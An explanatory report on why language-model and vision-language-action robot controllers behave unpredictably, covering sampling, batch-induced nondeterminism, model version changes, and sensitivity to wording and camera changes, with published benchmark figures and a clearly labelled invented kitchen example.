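# Unpredictable behaviour in robots controlled by language and vision-language models, and how scene information and explanations in the prompt affect it

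## How language models are used to control robots

Language models can control robots by turning an instruction in ordinary language, usually together with a camera image, into a plan, a computer program or a series of movements. A large language model (LLM) produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A vision-language model (VLM) is an LLM that also takes images as input, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further to output robot movements directly. The model that decides what the robot does is its controller.

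A conventional factory arm repeats the same path until someone edits its program. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models have displaced such rigid pipelines, and notes that the change brought "non-deterministic failure modes" that classical robotics did not have. A person can now tell a robot to "clean the kitchen" even if nobody has written a kitchen-cleaning routine for it, but the operator can no longer tell what the robot will do by reading a program. Most operators cannot retrain the model, but they do control the prompt, which is the text and images that the model receives with each request. This has led to interest in two remedies that change only the prompt. The first adds environment information, meaning facts about the scene, the robot and its recent actions. The second adds an explanatory hint, which asks the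 model to state what it attends to and why before it acts, or shows it an example of how to do so.

### From a sentence to a movement

Huang and colleagues divide a language-controlled robot into a planning module, a translation module, the hardware that moves, and a feedback loop. Google's *Task orchestration*, a small example for developers, has a stand-in for each part. In the example, Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLM for planning robot tasks (ER stands for "embodied reasoning"), controls an arm that has to put a blue block into an orange bowl.

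The developer's program sends the model a photograph of the table, a prompt, and a description of the only two functions the model may call. The prompt describes the arm, sets the origin for coordinates, and includes the instruction to put the block in the bowl. The `move` function takes two coordinates and a yes-or-no value for whether the arm should stay high above the table. The `setGripperState` function opens or closes the gripper.

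The model locates the block and the bowl in the photograph, works out their coordinates and returns function calls as structured text. The developer's program reads each call, runs the matching robot routine and sends a result back to the model, which then returns more calls or stops. In Google's sample output, the task takes nine commands: the gripper opens, the arm moves above the block, descends, grips, rises, moves above the bowl, descends, lets go and rises again. A limit of 15 rounds prevents the exchange from continuing indefinitely.

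The feedback in this sample is a placeholder. The "robot" only prints lines of text, and the program tells the model that every call succeeded, even a call to a function that does not exist. The sample run ends with the model reporting that the block is in the bowl, although no arm has moved it. This is acceptable in a tutorial, but if a developer kept that line of code on a real arm, the model could not detect that the block had slipped.

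Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes the general loop with a step that Google's sample lacks. At each turn $t$ the system collects an observation $o_t$, retrieves whatever it has stored in memory $m_t$, and obtains a proposed action from the model. It then validates the proposal before it executes anything. For unpredictability, the proposal $a_t$ is the step that matters:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid o_t, m_t)$$

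The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from". The model, $\pi_\theta$, gives a probability distribution over possible actions, so the same observation and memory can yield a different proposal next time. When validation happens outside the model, it is done by an external checker, which is software or hardware that can block or alter an action before the robot executes it. Safety standards also apply at this stage.

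### Skills, programs and movements

The two functions in the block example are skills, ready-made robot routines that a plan can call. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, name SayCan as an early system in which an LLM planned at this level. A model limited to a list of skills can pick the wrong skill or the wrong object, but it cannot invent a new arm movement. ER 2 is a current system of this type that works on real robots. Boston Dynamics connected its four-legged robot Spot to the model and asked it aloud for popcorn. According to Clubic's *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics ER‑2*, Spot found the packet in a room and brought it back without a preprogrammed route. A skill can be carried out in several ways. In Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, about an older version, the options include the robot's hardware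 interface, a specialised grasping model and a VLA.

A model can also write program code, an approach used by Code as Policies, another early system on Li and colleagues' list. Code allows loops, conditions and arithmetic, so a single answer can cover "move every cup away from the edge unless it is full", but it also gives the model more ways to make mistakes. The current example is again ER 2, which Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* describes as carrying out tasks either by calling the developer's functions or by running generated code. Code execution is available in the standard version but not in the streaming version, which is for live audio and video. Google's worked example uses function calls, and it is unclear how many developers use generated code instead.

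A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs the numbers that drive the arm instead of calling named routines. Its inputs are camera images and the instruction, often with readings from the robot's own body, such as joint positions and the opening of the gripper. Li and colleagues write it as a conditional distribution, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\leq t}, l)$, which gives the probability of each action $a_t$ given all observations so far and the instruction $l$. RT-2, which set the pattern for VLAs, treated movements as tokens. Systems of this type divide a continuous quantity, such as how far to move left, into bins, and the model picks a bin as it would pick a word. Many newer VLAs output continuous values instead. One method, flow matching, starts from random noise and transforms it into a movement. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that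 bins reuse the token prediction that language models already use, while continuous values give smoother and more precise motion but are harder to learn. Some VLAs also output a chunk of future actions from one observation, which makes the motion steadier but means the robot briefly acts on an outdated image.

Google DeepMind's newest VLA is Gemini Robotics 2.5. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presented it on 10 November as the company's most capable. So far only Google's robotics partners have it, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

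Companies combine these levels. In Google's system, an ER model analyses the instruction and the video and makes a plan, and the VLA generates the movement commands, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. The American company Figure uses a similar design in Helix-02, which has a VLM that runs 7 to 9 times a second and a faster network that sends joint commands 200 times a second, as described in Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026). Mistakes can occur at either level. For example, the planner may choose the wrong object even if the movement model then fetches it correctly.

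### What the operator cannot see

Developers use ER 2 through Google's programming interface, which accepts text, images, video and audio and returns text. Google does not give them access to the weights (the numbers set by training) or the internal states (the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer). This makes the model a black box to the operator, who can change the prompt and a few settings and observe the result, but cannot trace how the model produced it. If the model gives a written reason for its choice, that reason is also an output and does not show the operator the underlying computation.

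The company can also withdraw a model. Google shut down ER 1.6, the previous version, on 31 August 2026 and told users to switch to ER 2 by changing the model name in their code. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* dates the release of ER 1.6 to April, so a team that tested its prompts on that model in early summer soon had to test them again on ER 2.

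Anyone can download an open model such as OpenVLA, which has about seven billion parameters, run it on their own hardware and keep the same version for as long as they like. This prevents sudden replacement of the model but helps less with understanding its behaviour, because the parameters are numbers with no explanation of what they do. Where a model runs also makes little difference to how well a customer can understand it. Helix-02 runs on processors inside the robot, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay to each command, but a customer without access to the weights has equally little insight into how either model works.

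### Three kinds of unpredictability

This section and later ones use an invented example in which a person asks a robot arm on a kitchen counter, "Bring me the red mug." Two reddish mugs stand on the counter, a scarlet one on the left and a burgundy one on the right, with a kettle of just-boiled water between them. The person means the scarlet mug. The arm has four skills: `locate(object)`, `pick(object)`, `place(object, location)` and `hand_over(object)`. A good plan locates the scarlet mug, picks it up and hands it over.

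Run-to-run variation means that the same model produces different outputs from the same input. For example, the arm may get the same sentence and photograph twice, but the first plan is `pick(scarlet_mug)`, `hand_over(scarlet_mug)` and the second is `pick(burgundy_mug)`, `hand_over(burgundy_mug)`. Part of the cause is sampling, a random choice among likely tokens that developers can widen or narrow with a setting called temperature.

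Input sensitivity is a change in output caused by a change in input that should not matter. For example, the person says "fetch" instead of "bring", and the plan becomes `pick(kettle)`, `place(kettle, counter_edge)`, `pick(scarlet_mug)`, `hand_over(scarlet_mug)`. The robot delivers the right mug but leaves a kettle of boiling water on the edge of the counter. In a milder example from Huang and colleagues, "Pick up the red ball from the table" and "Grab the red ball off the table" can lead a robot to behave differently. One odd plan after a rewording is weak evidence of input sensitivity, because the original wording might also have produced it on another try. To tell input sensitivity from run-to-run variation, a tester has to run each wording many times and compare the two sets of plans.

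An ungrounded plan does not fit the scene or the robot's abilities. Here the model returns `pick(scarlet_mug)`, `place(scarlet_mug, tray)`, `carry(tray)`, but there is no tray, and the arm has no skill called `carry`. If the software does not handle missing locations properly, the mug may end up on the floor. Such a plan can be the same in every run, but it still counts as unpredictable because nothing in the request or the kitchen would lead the operator to expect it. Google's article on ER 1.5 gives an example of a prompt that guards against this problem. The prompt asks the model to point to several items in a photograph of a kitchen, including a unicorn, and tells it to include only objects that are present. Google says this instruction is meant to prevent the model from marking a unicorn that is not there.

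Google's current advice to developers who use ER 2 covers all three problems. Google suggests trying a common synonym if a term does not work, and warns that the model will occasionally "hallucinate", above all with ambiguous prompts or unfamiliar inputs. For high-precision tasks, it recommends averaging the results of several queries to reduce the variance of spatial outputs. Averaging is sound when every answer points to the same object and the points differ by a few millimetres. It would be a bad idea in the invented kitchen if half the answers pointed to the scarlet mug and half to the burgundy one, because the average would be a point on the kettle.

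### Success rate and agreement

The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. Agreement between repeated runs measures something else: how often the controller produces the same plan from the same input. One simple way to compute it is to take all possible pairs of runs and count the share in which both plans are the same. If $n$ runs produce several distinct plans, and plan $i$ occurs $c_i$ times, then

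$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose the kitchen arm gets the same request and photograph ten times with its original prompt and ten times with each of two revised prompts. The numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Plans in ten runs | Success rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Scarlet mug 6 times, always by the same plan; burgundy mug 4 times, always by the same plan | 60% | 47% |
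| Revision A | Scarlet mug straight away 3 times, after moving the kettle 3 times, after moving the other mug 3 times; burgundy mug once | 90% | 20% |
| Revision B | Burgundy mug 10 times, always by the same plan | 0% | 100% |

Revision A is clearly better than the original prompt by the number of mugs delivered. But it also makes the robot lift a hot kettle in three runs out of ten, which the original prompt never did, and a person standing at the counter cannot know in which runs this will happen. Revision B is useless as it stands, but its fault appears in the first test and stays the same from run to run while someone fixes it.

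Agreement depends on what counts as "the same plan". If only the choice of mug matters, agreement is 80% for revision A and 47% for the original. That measure suits a person who only wants the right mug, but not one whose hand is near the kettle, because it ignores the path of the arm. A study that reports agreement therefore has to state whether it compared the exact text, the sequence of skills, the target object or the path of the arm.

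Xu recommends that developers report robustness under variability alongside success rate, but company announcements tend to give only the success rate. Google DeepMind's 96% success rate comes from a pilot in which Apollo 2 humanoids running Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted metal brackets into trays at two Mercedes-Benz plants, and nobody outside the company has verified it. Figure's more recent system, Helix 2.5, completed whole household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes 56% of the time, against 9% for a comparable model without pretraining on human behaviour, according to company figures in Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. A robot that always succeeded in the same 17 homes and always failed in the other 13 would score about 57%, and so would one that succeeded slightly more than half the time in every home. An owner could learn within a day or two whether the first robot could make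 the bed, but would have to check the second robot's work every time.

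## Why the same prompt can produce different plans

A language model writes a plan one token at a time, adding each token to its input before it computes the next. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, the decoder, converts the scores into probabilities and selects a token. The same prompt can lead to different plans because the decoder usually selects at random and because the scores can vary slightly between runs.

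### Sampling and temperature

Temperature, written $T$, affects sampling by rescaling the scores. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the usual formula, known as the softmax. For token $i$ with score $y_i$, in a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model in the invented kitchen has already written `pick(` and only two tokens have a real chance of coming next, "scarlet" with a score of 3 and "burgundy" with a score of 2. Their relative probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, which is 1. Dividing the scores by a small $T$ increases that difference and makes "scarlet" more likely.

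| Temperature | Scarlet | Burgundy | Chance that two runs pick the same mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 98.7% |

So at temperature 1 this robot brings the wrong mug about one time in four, even though the model scores the right one higher. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the decoder takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling.

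A program generates the "random" numbers used in sampling from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that a sampled output is fully reproducible if the seed, the model's weights, the input, the decoding settings and the arithmetic all stay the same. A customer of an online service controls at most a few of these. In a VLA that uses flow matching, different starting noise can also lead to a different movement.

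### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

Without random sampling, identical input should give identical output. Atil and colleagues tested this on five models and eight multiple-choice tasks, with ten runs each at temperature 0 and a fixed seed. Accuracy varied between runs by up to 15%. In one setting, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to only half of the college mathematics questions, and it did not produce the same text all ten times for any question. These models are now old, but the variation comes from how servers run models, and that cause is still present.

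The variation begins with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the result of adding several numbers can depend on their order. In a format that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1238, which rounds to 1240. A model performs a huge number of such additions for every token.

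*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, attributes the changing order to variation in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. In a large batch, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. Some cores would be idle if the software did the same with a small batch, so it splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. The additions then happen in a different order and round differently. The paper argues against the popular explanation that the order changes because the GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. The operations that produce text do not depend on which core finishes first, and a GPU that multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times returned exactly the same result each time.

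Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. A robot that requests a plan when the service is busy may therefore get slightly different scores than it would at a quiet time, even though the content of other users' requests is not mixed into its own. The provider could truthfully call its server deterministic, because the same complete set of requests would always give the same results, but the robot's operator sees only the robot's own request.

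To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with answers of 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one occurred 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then replaced the usual GPU routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With these routines, all 1,000 answers were identical.

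Both birthplaces are correct, so nobody was misled, but a similar change in a robot's plan could matter, depending on where it falls. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a model with half a billion parameters on single requests and then on batches of 32. The top-scoring token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps, always where the two best scores had been less than 0.05 apart. By that standard, the kitchen model above, with its gap of a whole unit, is safe from batch effects at temperature 0. But if a model scores two mugs almost equally, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the arm picks up.

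In their measurements, the effect of batch size also depended on the length of the input. Changing the batch size had no effect with inputs of 512 tokens, but with 384 tokens and batches of 8 or 16, it shifted the gap between the two best scores in about 54% of steps. These lengths are specific to one model on one type of GPU. More generally, though, a developer could measure perfect repeatability and then lose it by changing the length of the prompt by a few lines.

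Rounding also matters at temperatures above 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities instead of finished text in four models, including the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, which was given only text questions. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably with the batch, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. A fixed seed therefore doesn't guarantee the same output. For example, if the seed produces the random number 0.735 and "scarlet" covers the range from 0 to 0.731, the decoder selects "burgundy". If a different batch raises the probability of "scarlet" to 0.74, the decoder selects "scarlet" with the same seed.

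### What deterministic serving costs

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they don't use some of the optimizations that make a GPU fast. In Thinking Machines' own test, one GPU took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with an improved routine.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and found that it processed 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second than the normal mode. A request for deterministic output also slows the other requests in its batch. With 11 requests in the batch, the server produced 931 tokens per second, but when one of them required deterministic output, all 11 had to use the slower routines and the total fell to 415.

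For a robot, the delay before a plan arrives may matter more than the server's total output. At 12 requests per second, the deterministic mode raised the median time for a complete answer from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. The slowest one percent of answers took at least 28 seconds, compared with about 13 in the normal mode. Stopping for half a minute between two steps is more dangerous when a robot arm is holding a full mug over someone's lap than when it is over an empty counter.

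Gond and colleagues propose an alternative called LLM-42. The server generates tokens the fast way, then recomputes them in fixed-size blocks so that the additions always happen in the same order. It releases the tokens that match, discards everything after the first mismatch, and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. With one deterministic request in 11, the server produced 911 tokens per second, within 3% of the normal speed. It does the extra computation only for requests that need determinism. The tests used a model of eight billion parameters, so the slowdown for a much larger planning model is unknown.

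Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty took another approach, training the model to produce fewer near-ties by penalising small gaps between the two best scores. The share of answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. A robot operator would get more wrong answers, and repeatability would still be far from complete. They also found a simpler remedy, which is to use 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This takes roughly twice the memory and computation, but not one token changed in 32,640 steps.

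An operator who runs an open model on the robot's own computer may not need special measures to get repeatable output. A computer that serves a single robot has no other requests to combine, whereas a company with thousands of customers combines requests because serving them one at a time would be too expensive. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, the results were deterministic. This holds only while the hardware and software stay the same, because a different GPU or a new software version can change the order of the additions.

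### Model versions and missing settings

A provider can also replace the model behind the prompt, as Google did when it shut down Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. Even versions with nearly the same name can perform differently. In *RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023), several robot arms coordinated their work through a written conversation, with an LLM writing each arm's part. The paper also tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on questions about such situations. When asked what a robot should say to its partners before it acts, for example before it takes hold of a cabinet door, the March version answered 79% of the questions correctly and the June version 57%. On questions about what had happened earlier in the task, the June version scored a little higher, 91% against 84%, but that difference could be due to chance.

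A team that had built its robot on the March version would have seen its unchanged prompts perform worse on one task. Repeating a prompt ten times in one afternoon cannot reveal this. To detect it, the team needs to keep a set of test scenes and rerun them whenever the provider announces a new version.

Some interfaces offer no temperature setting. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, lacks one, which is partly why Yagubyan (2026) left it out of the overall results in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*. The operator of such a model can measure how much its plans vary but cannot reduce the variation by lowering the temperature.

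### How variation builds up over a plan

A plan contains many decisions, and two runs produce the same plan only if they agree on every one. Let $r_k$ be the chance that two runs which have agreed so far also agree on decision $k$. For a plan with $n$ decisions,

$$P(\text{same plan}) = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n$$

If there are 30 decisions and each recurs with probability 0.98, the two runs agree on all of them only about 55% of the time ($0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$). Even a decisive model can diverge this often. In a choice between two options, a 0.98 chance of recurrence means that the model gives one of them a probability of 99%.

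| Chance of agreement at each decision | 10 decisions | 30 decisions | 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The decisions in a real plan are not all equally certain. A plan with 29 certain decisions and one that recurs 55% of the time has the same overall agreement as a plan with 30 decisions that each recur 98% of the time, but it is much easier to fix. The operator can find the one uncertain decision, which in the kitchen example is probably the colour of the mug, and specify it in the prompt.

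Early differences also tend to cause later ones, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In the Feynman test, two answers picked at random agreed on the 103rd token 98.4% of the time, but at most 7.7% of pairs were entirely identical. Gond and colleagues saw the same pattern when they generated several hundred answers once one at a time and once in batches. Typically hundreds of tokens matched, then one differed, and after that the two texts hardly ever matched for more than a few tokens in a row. A robot's actions also change its later input, so if the arm moves the kettle in one run but not in the other, the next photographs will differ too.

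However, different text does not always mean different actions. Yagubyan's study measured the two separately, though in office assistants rather than robots. Six models each carried out 19 tasks ten times at temperature 1, calling simulated tools for e-mail, calendars, product searches and the like. Each tool has a name and takes arguments, much like a robot's skill. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, then converted the count into a similarity between 0 and 1. The average was 0.87, and the corresponding figure for the arguments, such as a search term or a date, was 0.69. The final written messages matched exactly less than 5% of the time.

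In the same study, 90.2% of runs were correct where the sequence of tools was most stable, against 61.2% where it was least stable. Variation in the arguments had no measurable effect on correctness, and Yagubyan calls it benign. That conclusion does not carry over to robots. An e-mail search for "Alice" finds the same messages as a search for "alice", but `pick(scarlet_mug)` and `pick(burgundy_mug)` use the same skill and bring different mugs. Two runs that differ only in this way would score a perfect 1 for their sequence of tools. The arguments of a robot's skills specify the object, the place and sometimes the coordinates, so many of the dangerous mistakes would be in the arguments.

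When two runs diverged, they did so in the first or second step 60% of the time, and Yagubyan suggests checking those steps against a reference run. This is easy to do, but most of the tasks needed only two or three calls, so there were few later steps in which to diverge. A longer task, such as clearing a whole kitchen, has many more. The study also had no comparison at temperature 0, so it cannot show how much of the variation came from sampling.

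Whether a request was vague or precise made a clearer difference. The similarity of the arguments between runs was 0.52 for vague tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 for precise ones. These figures do not measure success, but they give some reason to expect that a more specific prompt would also make a robot's plans more consistent.

### Evidence from robots

Direct evidence from robots is limited. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface in which a person types a task, GPT 5.1 writes a plan for two robot arms, and the person watches the plan in a simulation before the real arms move. Each of 35 participants did one job three times, using a different version of the interface each time. The job was setting a table, preparing a snack or clearing up. One version of the interface hid the plan, another showed its main steps, and the full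 version let participants inspect and edit every step.

Six participants reported that similar prompts had produced different plans. One was still confused about having succeeded in the first trial and failed in the other two "despite giving the same prompts". Schroder and colleagues found that in some of these failures, the model had ordered the steps differently from a plan that had worked before, which left an arm in a position from which it could not reach the next point. The participants did not know this and found the robot frustrating.

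These reports show that ordinary users notice the problem, but they do not measure how common it is, because nobody ran the same prompt repeatedly and counted the different plans. Some of the differences may have come from the wording, since the prompts were "similar" rather than identical. Even when the wording was the same, the input could differ, because the model received object positions from a camera and those can shift slightly between trials.

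The full interface gave people a stronger sense of control than the version that hid the plan (an average rating of 3.50 against 3.15), and they found the system more transparent. It did not significantly raise task success, and the study did not measure whether it made plans more alike. It did give people a chance to catch a bad plan before the arms moved, which is useful even if the next plan is just as unpredictable.

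An older result from RoCo suggests that lowering the temperature to reduce this variation can also make planning less successful. Mandi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to plan paths for several agents through a small three-dimensional grid with obstacles, told it about any collisions, and let it retry. Over 30 runs, planning succeeded most often at a temperature of about 0.6. Retries alone do not explain this, because 0.6 also gave the most successes on the first attempt.

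Each run had a new random layout, so the experiment measured success rate and not agreement between runs. Thirty runs are also too few to distinguish settings that differ by a few percentage points, and the model dates from 2023, so the result does not justify setting a current robot's temperature to 0.6. It is still a good reason to measure the success rate again after lowering the temperature, because a steadier planner is not necessarily a better one.

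### A repeatable plan can be repeatably wrong

Suppose the kitchen model assigns a probability of 55% to the burgundy mug and 45% to the scarlet one, and the person wants the scarlet one. At temperature 1, the arm brings the right mug 45% of the time, and two runs agree about 50% of the time. At temperature 0 with batch-invariant routines, the arm brings the burgundy mug every time, so all runs agree but none succeeds.

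As with revision B in the earlier example, this robot's fault at least appears in the first test. But ten identical plans also make the model look confident, and the operator cannot tell from them that it was almost evenly split. Sampling several plans at a higher temperature would have revealed this.

A deterministic model is also guaranteed to repeat its plan only when the input is identical. If the person steps aside and the light on the counter changes, the next photograph is a new input, so the plan may differ.

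## Why small changes in wording or camera image change the action

A robot's action can change when a person rephrases a request or knocks the camera slightly out of place, even if the model always gives the same output for the same input. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that medical vision-language models running without random sampling changed between 3.3% and 36.8% of their answers, depending on the model, when only the wording of a question changed. In robots, much of this sensitivity comes from training data that contain few wordings and few views of each task.

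### How narrow training data make a model sensitive

Developers usually train a VLA by imitation. They record demonstrations, each with camera images, an instruction and the movements that completed the task, and adjust the model's parameters until it assigns those movements a high probability. Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*, write the goal of this training as

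$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_k \sum_t \log P(a_t^k \mid s_t^k, h_t^k, i_k; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $a_t^k$ for the action at step $t$ of demonstration $k$, $s_t^k$ for the scene at that step, $h_t^k$ for what happened before it, and $i_k$ for the instruction. The formula doesn't distinguish a good reason for an action from a coincidence. If the scarlet mug is on the left in every kitchen demonstration, "reach to the left" predicts the demonstrated movement just as well as "find the scarlet mug". The model may learn either rule, and nobody can tell which until someone moves the mug to the right.

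Such coincidences are common in LIBERO, the simulated set of 130 tabletop tasks on which most developers of vision-language-action models report their results. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual test reuses the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects, goals and surroundings. Only the starting positions of the objects change, by amounts too small to notice. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) reports that the four commonly used groups of tasks have just 40 instructions in total. A model can therefore score close to 100% by learning 40 sentences and the scenes that go with them.

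Changing a word can change the action because the model receives words as tokens, and words that mean the same to a person are different tokens to the model. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) reports that changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised a VLA's success rate by 44 percentage points in one simulated task.

The model has learned which movement goes with which picture. When the camera moves, a mug that has stayed in place on the counter appears in a different part of the picture, so the learned movement ends in the wrong place. A new lamp changes the colours in the picture but not the mug's position in it. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) adds that models which express movements in fixed room coordinates are the most brittle when the camera moves, because the same intention, such as gripping a handle, can require very different numbers after a change of viewpoint or starting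 pose.

### An early test on VIMA

Wu and colleagues, a group led from the University of Maryland, were among the first to measure the problem in robots. They tested VIMA, a model trained specifically for simulated tabletop tasks. VIMA is now old, so its results are weak evidence of how often a current robot would fail, but the experiment is worth describing because people still cite its figures.

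VIMA's instructions follow a template of action, object and target, filled from a small vocabulary, as in "Put the red swirl block into the purple container". The simulator also supplied a colour image and a segmentation map, in which every pixel carries the number of the object it belongs to. There were four tasks:

- *Visual manipulation*: put a named object into a named container.
- *Scene understanding*: find the objects that have a certain texture in a reference picture and put them into a container.
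- *Sweep without exceeding*: sweep a set number of objects into a marked area without crossing a line.
- *Pick in order then restore*: move an object through several containers in a given order, then return it to the original one.

For each task, Wu and colleagues ran 150 scenarios under every kind of change. They reworded instructions with a simple paraphrase, a paraphrase of more than 50 words, or elaborate substitutes for the adjectives or the nouns. They also altered the images. The success rates, in percent, include these:

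| Change | Visual manipulation | Scene understanding | Sweep | Pick in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 48.0 |
| Simple paraphrase | 76.7 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 16.0 |
| Long paraphrase | 66.0 | 95.3 | 88.7 | 8.7 |
| Nouns replaced | 66.7 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 8.7 |
| Heavy noise in the image | 98.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 17.3 |
| Image shifted by 5% of its size | 90.0 | 99.3 | 88.7 | 20.0 |
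| Image rotated by at most 2 degrees | 13.3 | 5.3 | 48.7 | 0.0 |
| False object in the segmentation map | 68.0 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 17.3 |

Some of the rewordings changed the content of the instruction. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each one kept the same information. For visual manipulation, simple paraphrases scored 0.79 out of 1 on average, but those with new adjectives scored 0.13 and those with new nouns 0.09. In one published example, the rewriting model described the purple container as having a "swirling design", which the original instruction did not mention. In the task with a fixed order, paraphrases tended to leave out steps, and even the simple ones scored only 0.06. A robot that fails after such a rewording may have correctly followed the instruction it was given. The best evidence of sensitivity to wording is therefore the fall from 98.7% to 76.7%, because the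 paraphrases in that test mostly kept the original meaning (for example, "Place the crimson swirling block inside the violet receptacle").

Image similarity did not predict how much a change to the camera image harmed visual manipulation. On a standard similarity index, where 1 means identical, the noisy images scored 0.06 and the rotated ones 0.88, yet noise had almost no effect on manipulation and rotation nearly destroyed it. Part of the reason is that noise leaves every object where it was. But the movement of objects in the image can't explain why the shift did so little harm. The shift moved everything by 5% of the image's width, while a two-degree rotation moves a point at the middle of the image's edge by less than 2%.

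Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference, and it could be an artefact of the test. Rotating an image, unlike shifting it, means calculating new pixel values from neighbouring ones. If the software did this to the segmentation map, it would have blended the numbers that identify objects into meaningless ones. Cropping and warping, which also require new pixel values, did about as much damage as rotation. Whatever the cause, the 13.3% is not a safe estimate of the effect of a two-degree camera tilt on a real robot.

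The study has three editions, which report different averages. The earliest, *On the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics* (Wu, Xian and colleagues, 2024), gives an average loss of 21.2% for rewording and 30.2% for image changes across three systems, KnowNo, VIMA and Instruct2Act. *Highlighting the Safety Concerns*, the source of the table above, covers only VIMA and gives 19.4% and 29.1%. The latest edition, *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics* (Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues), gives 22.2% and 14.6%, but these figures compare two systems rather than two kinds of change. The drop from 30.2% to 14.6% therefore doesn't show that robots became better at coping with altered images.

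The 29.1% figure for VIMA is a mean over nine image changes whose effects varied widely. Rotation, cropping and warping each lowered performance by about 68 points, and the other six lowered it by between 2 and 24.

### Camera, lighting and position changes in newer models

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended LIBERO to 10,030 test cases with seven kinds of change. Enough later developers have adopted it that different generations of models can be compared. The table gives success rates in percent. The first two rows come from *LIBERO-Plus*, the next two from *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026), and the last from *ΔWAM* (2026), which describes a "world-action model", a controller that also learns to predict how the scene will change.

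| Model | No change | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Lighting | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 68.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 74.2 |
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 94.9 | 74.9 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 58.4 |

These models have similar scores in the first column, without changes, but differ widely in how well they handle changes. π0.5 is far steadier than its predecessor, π0, when the camera or the arm starts somewhere else. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 scores slightly higher than π0.5 without changes, but about half as high as π0.5 when the arm starts in a different pose. Across the six models that Wang and colleagues tested, those that scored higher without changes tended slightly to score lower with them, although six models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

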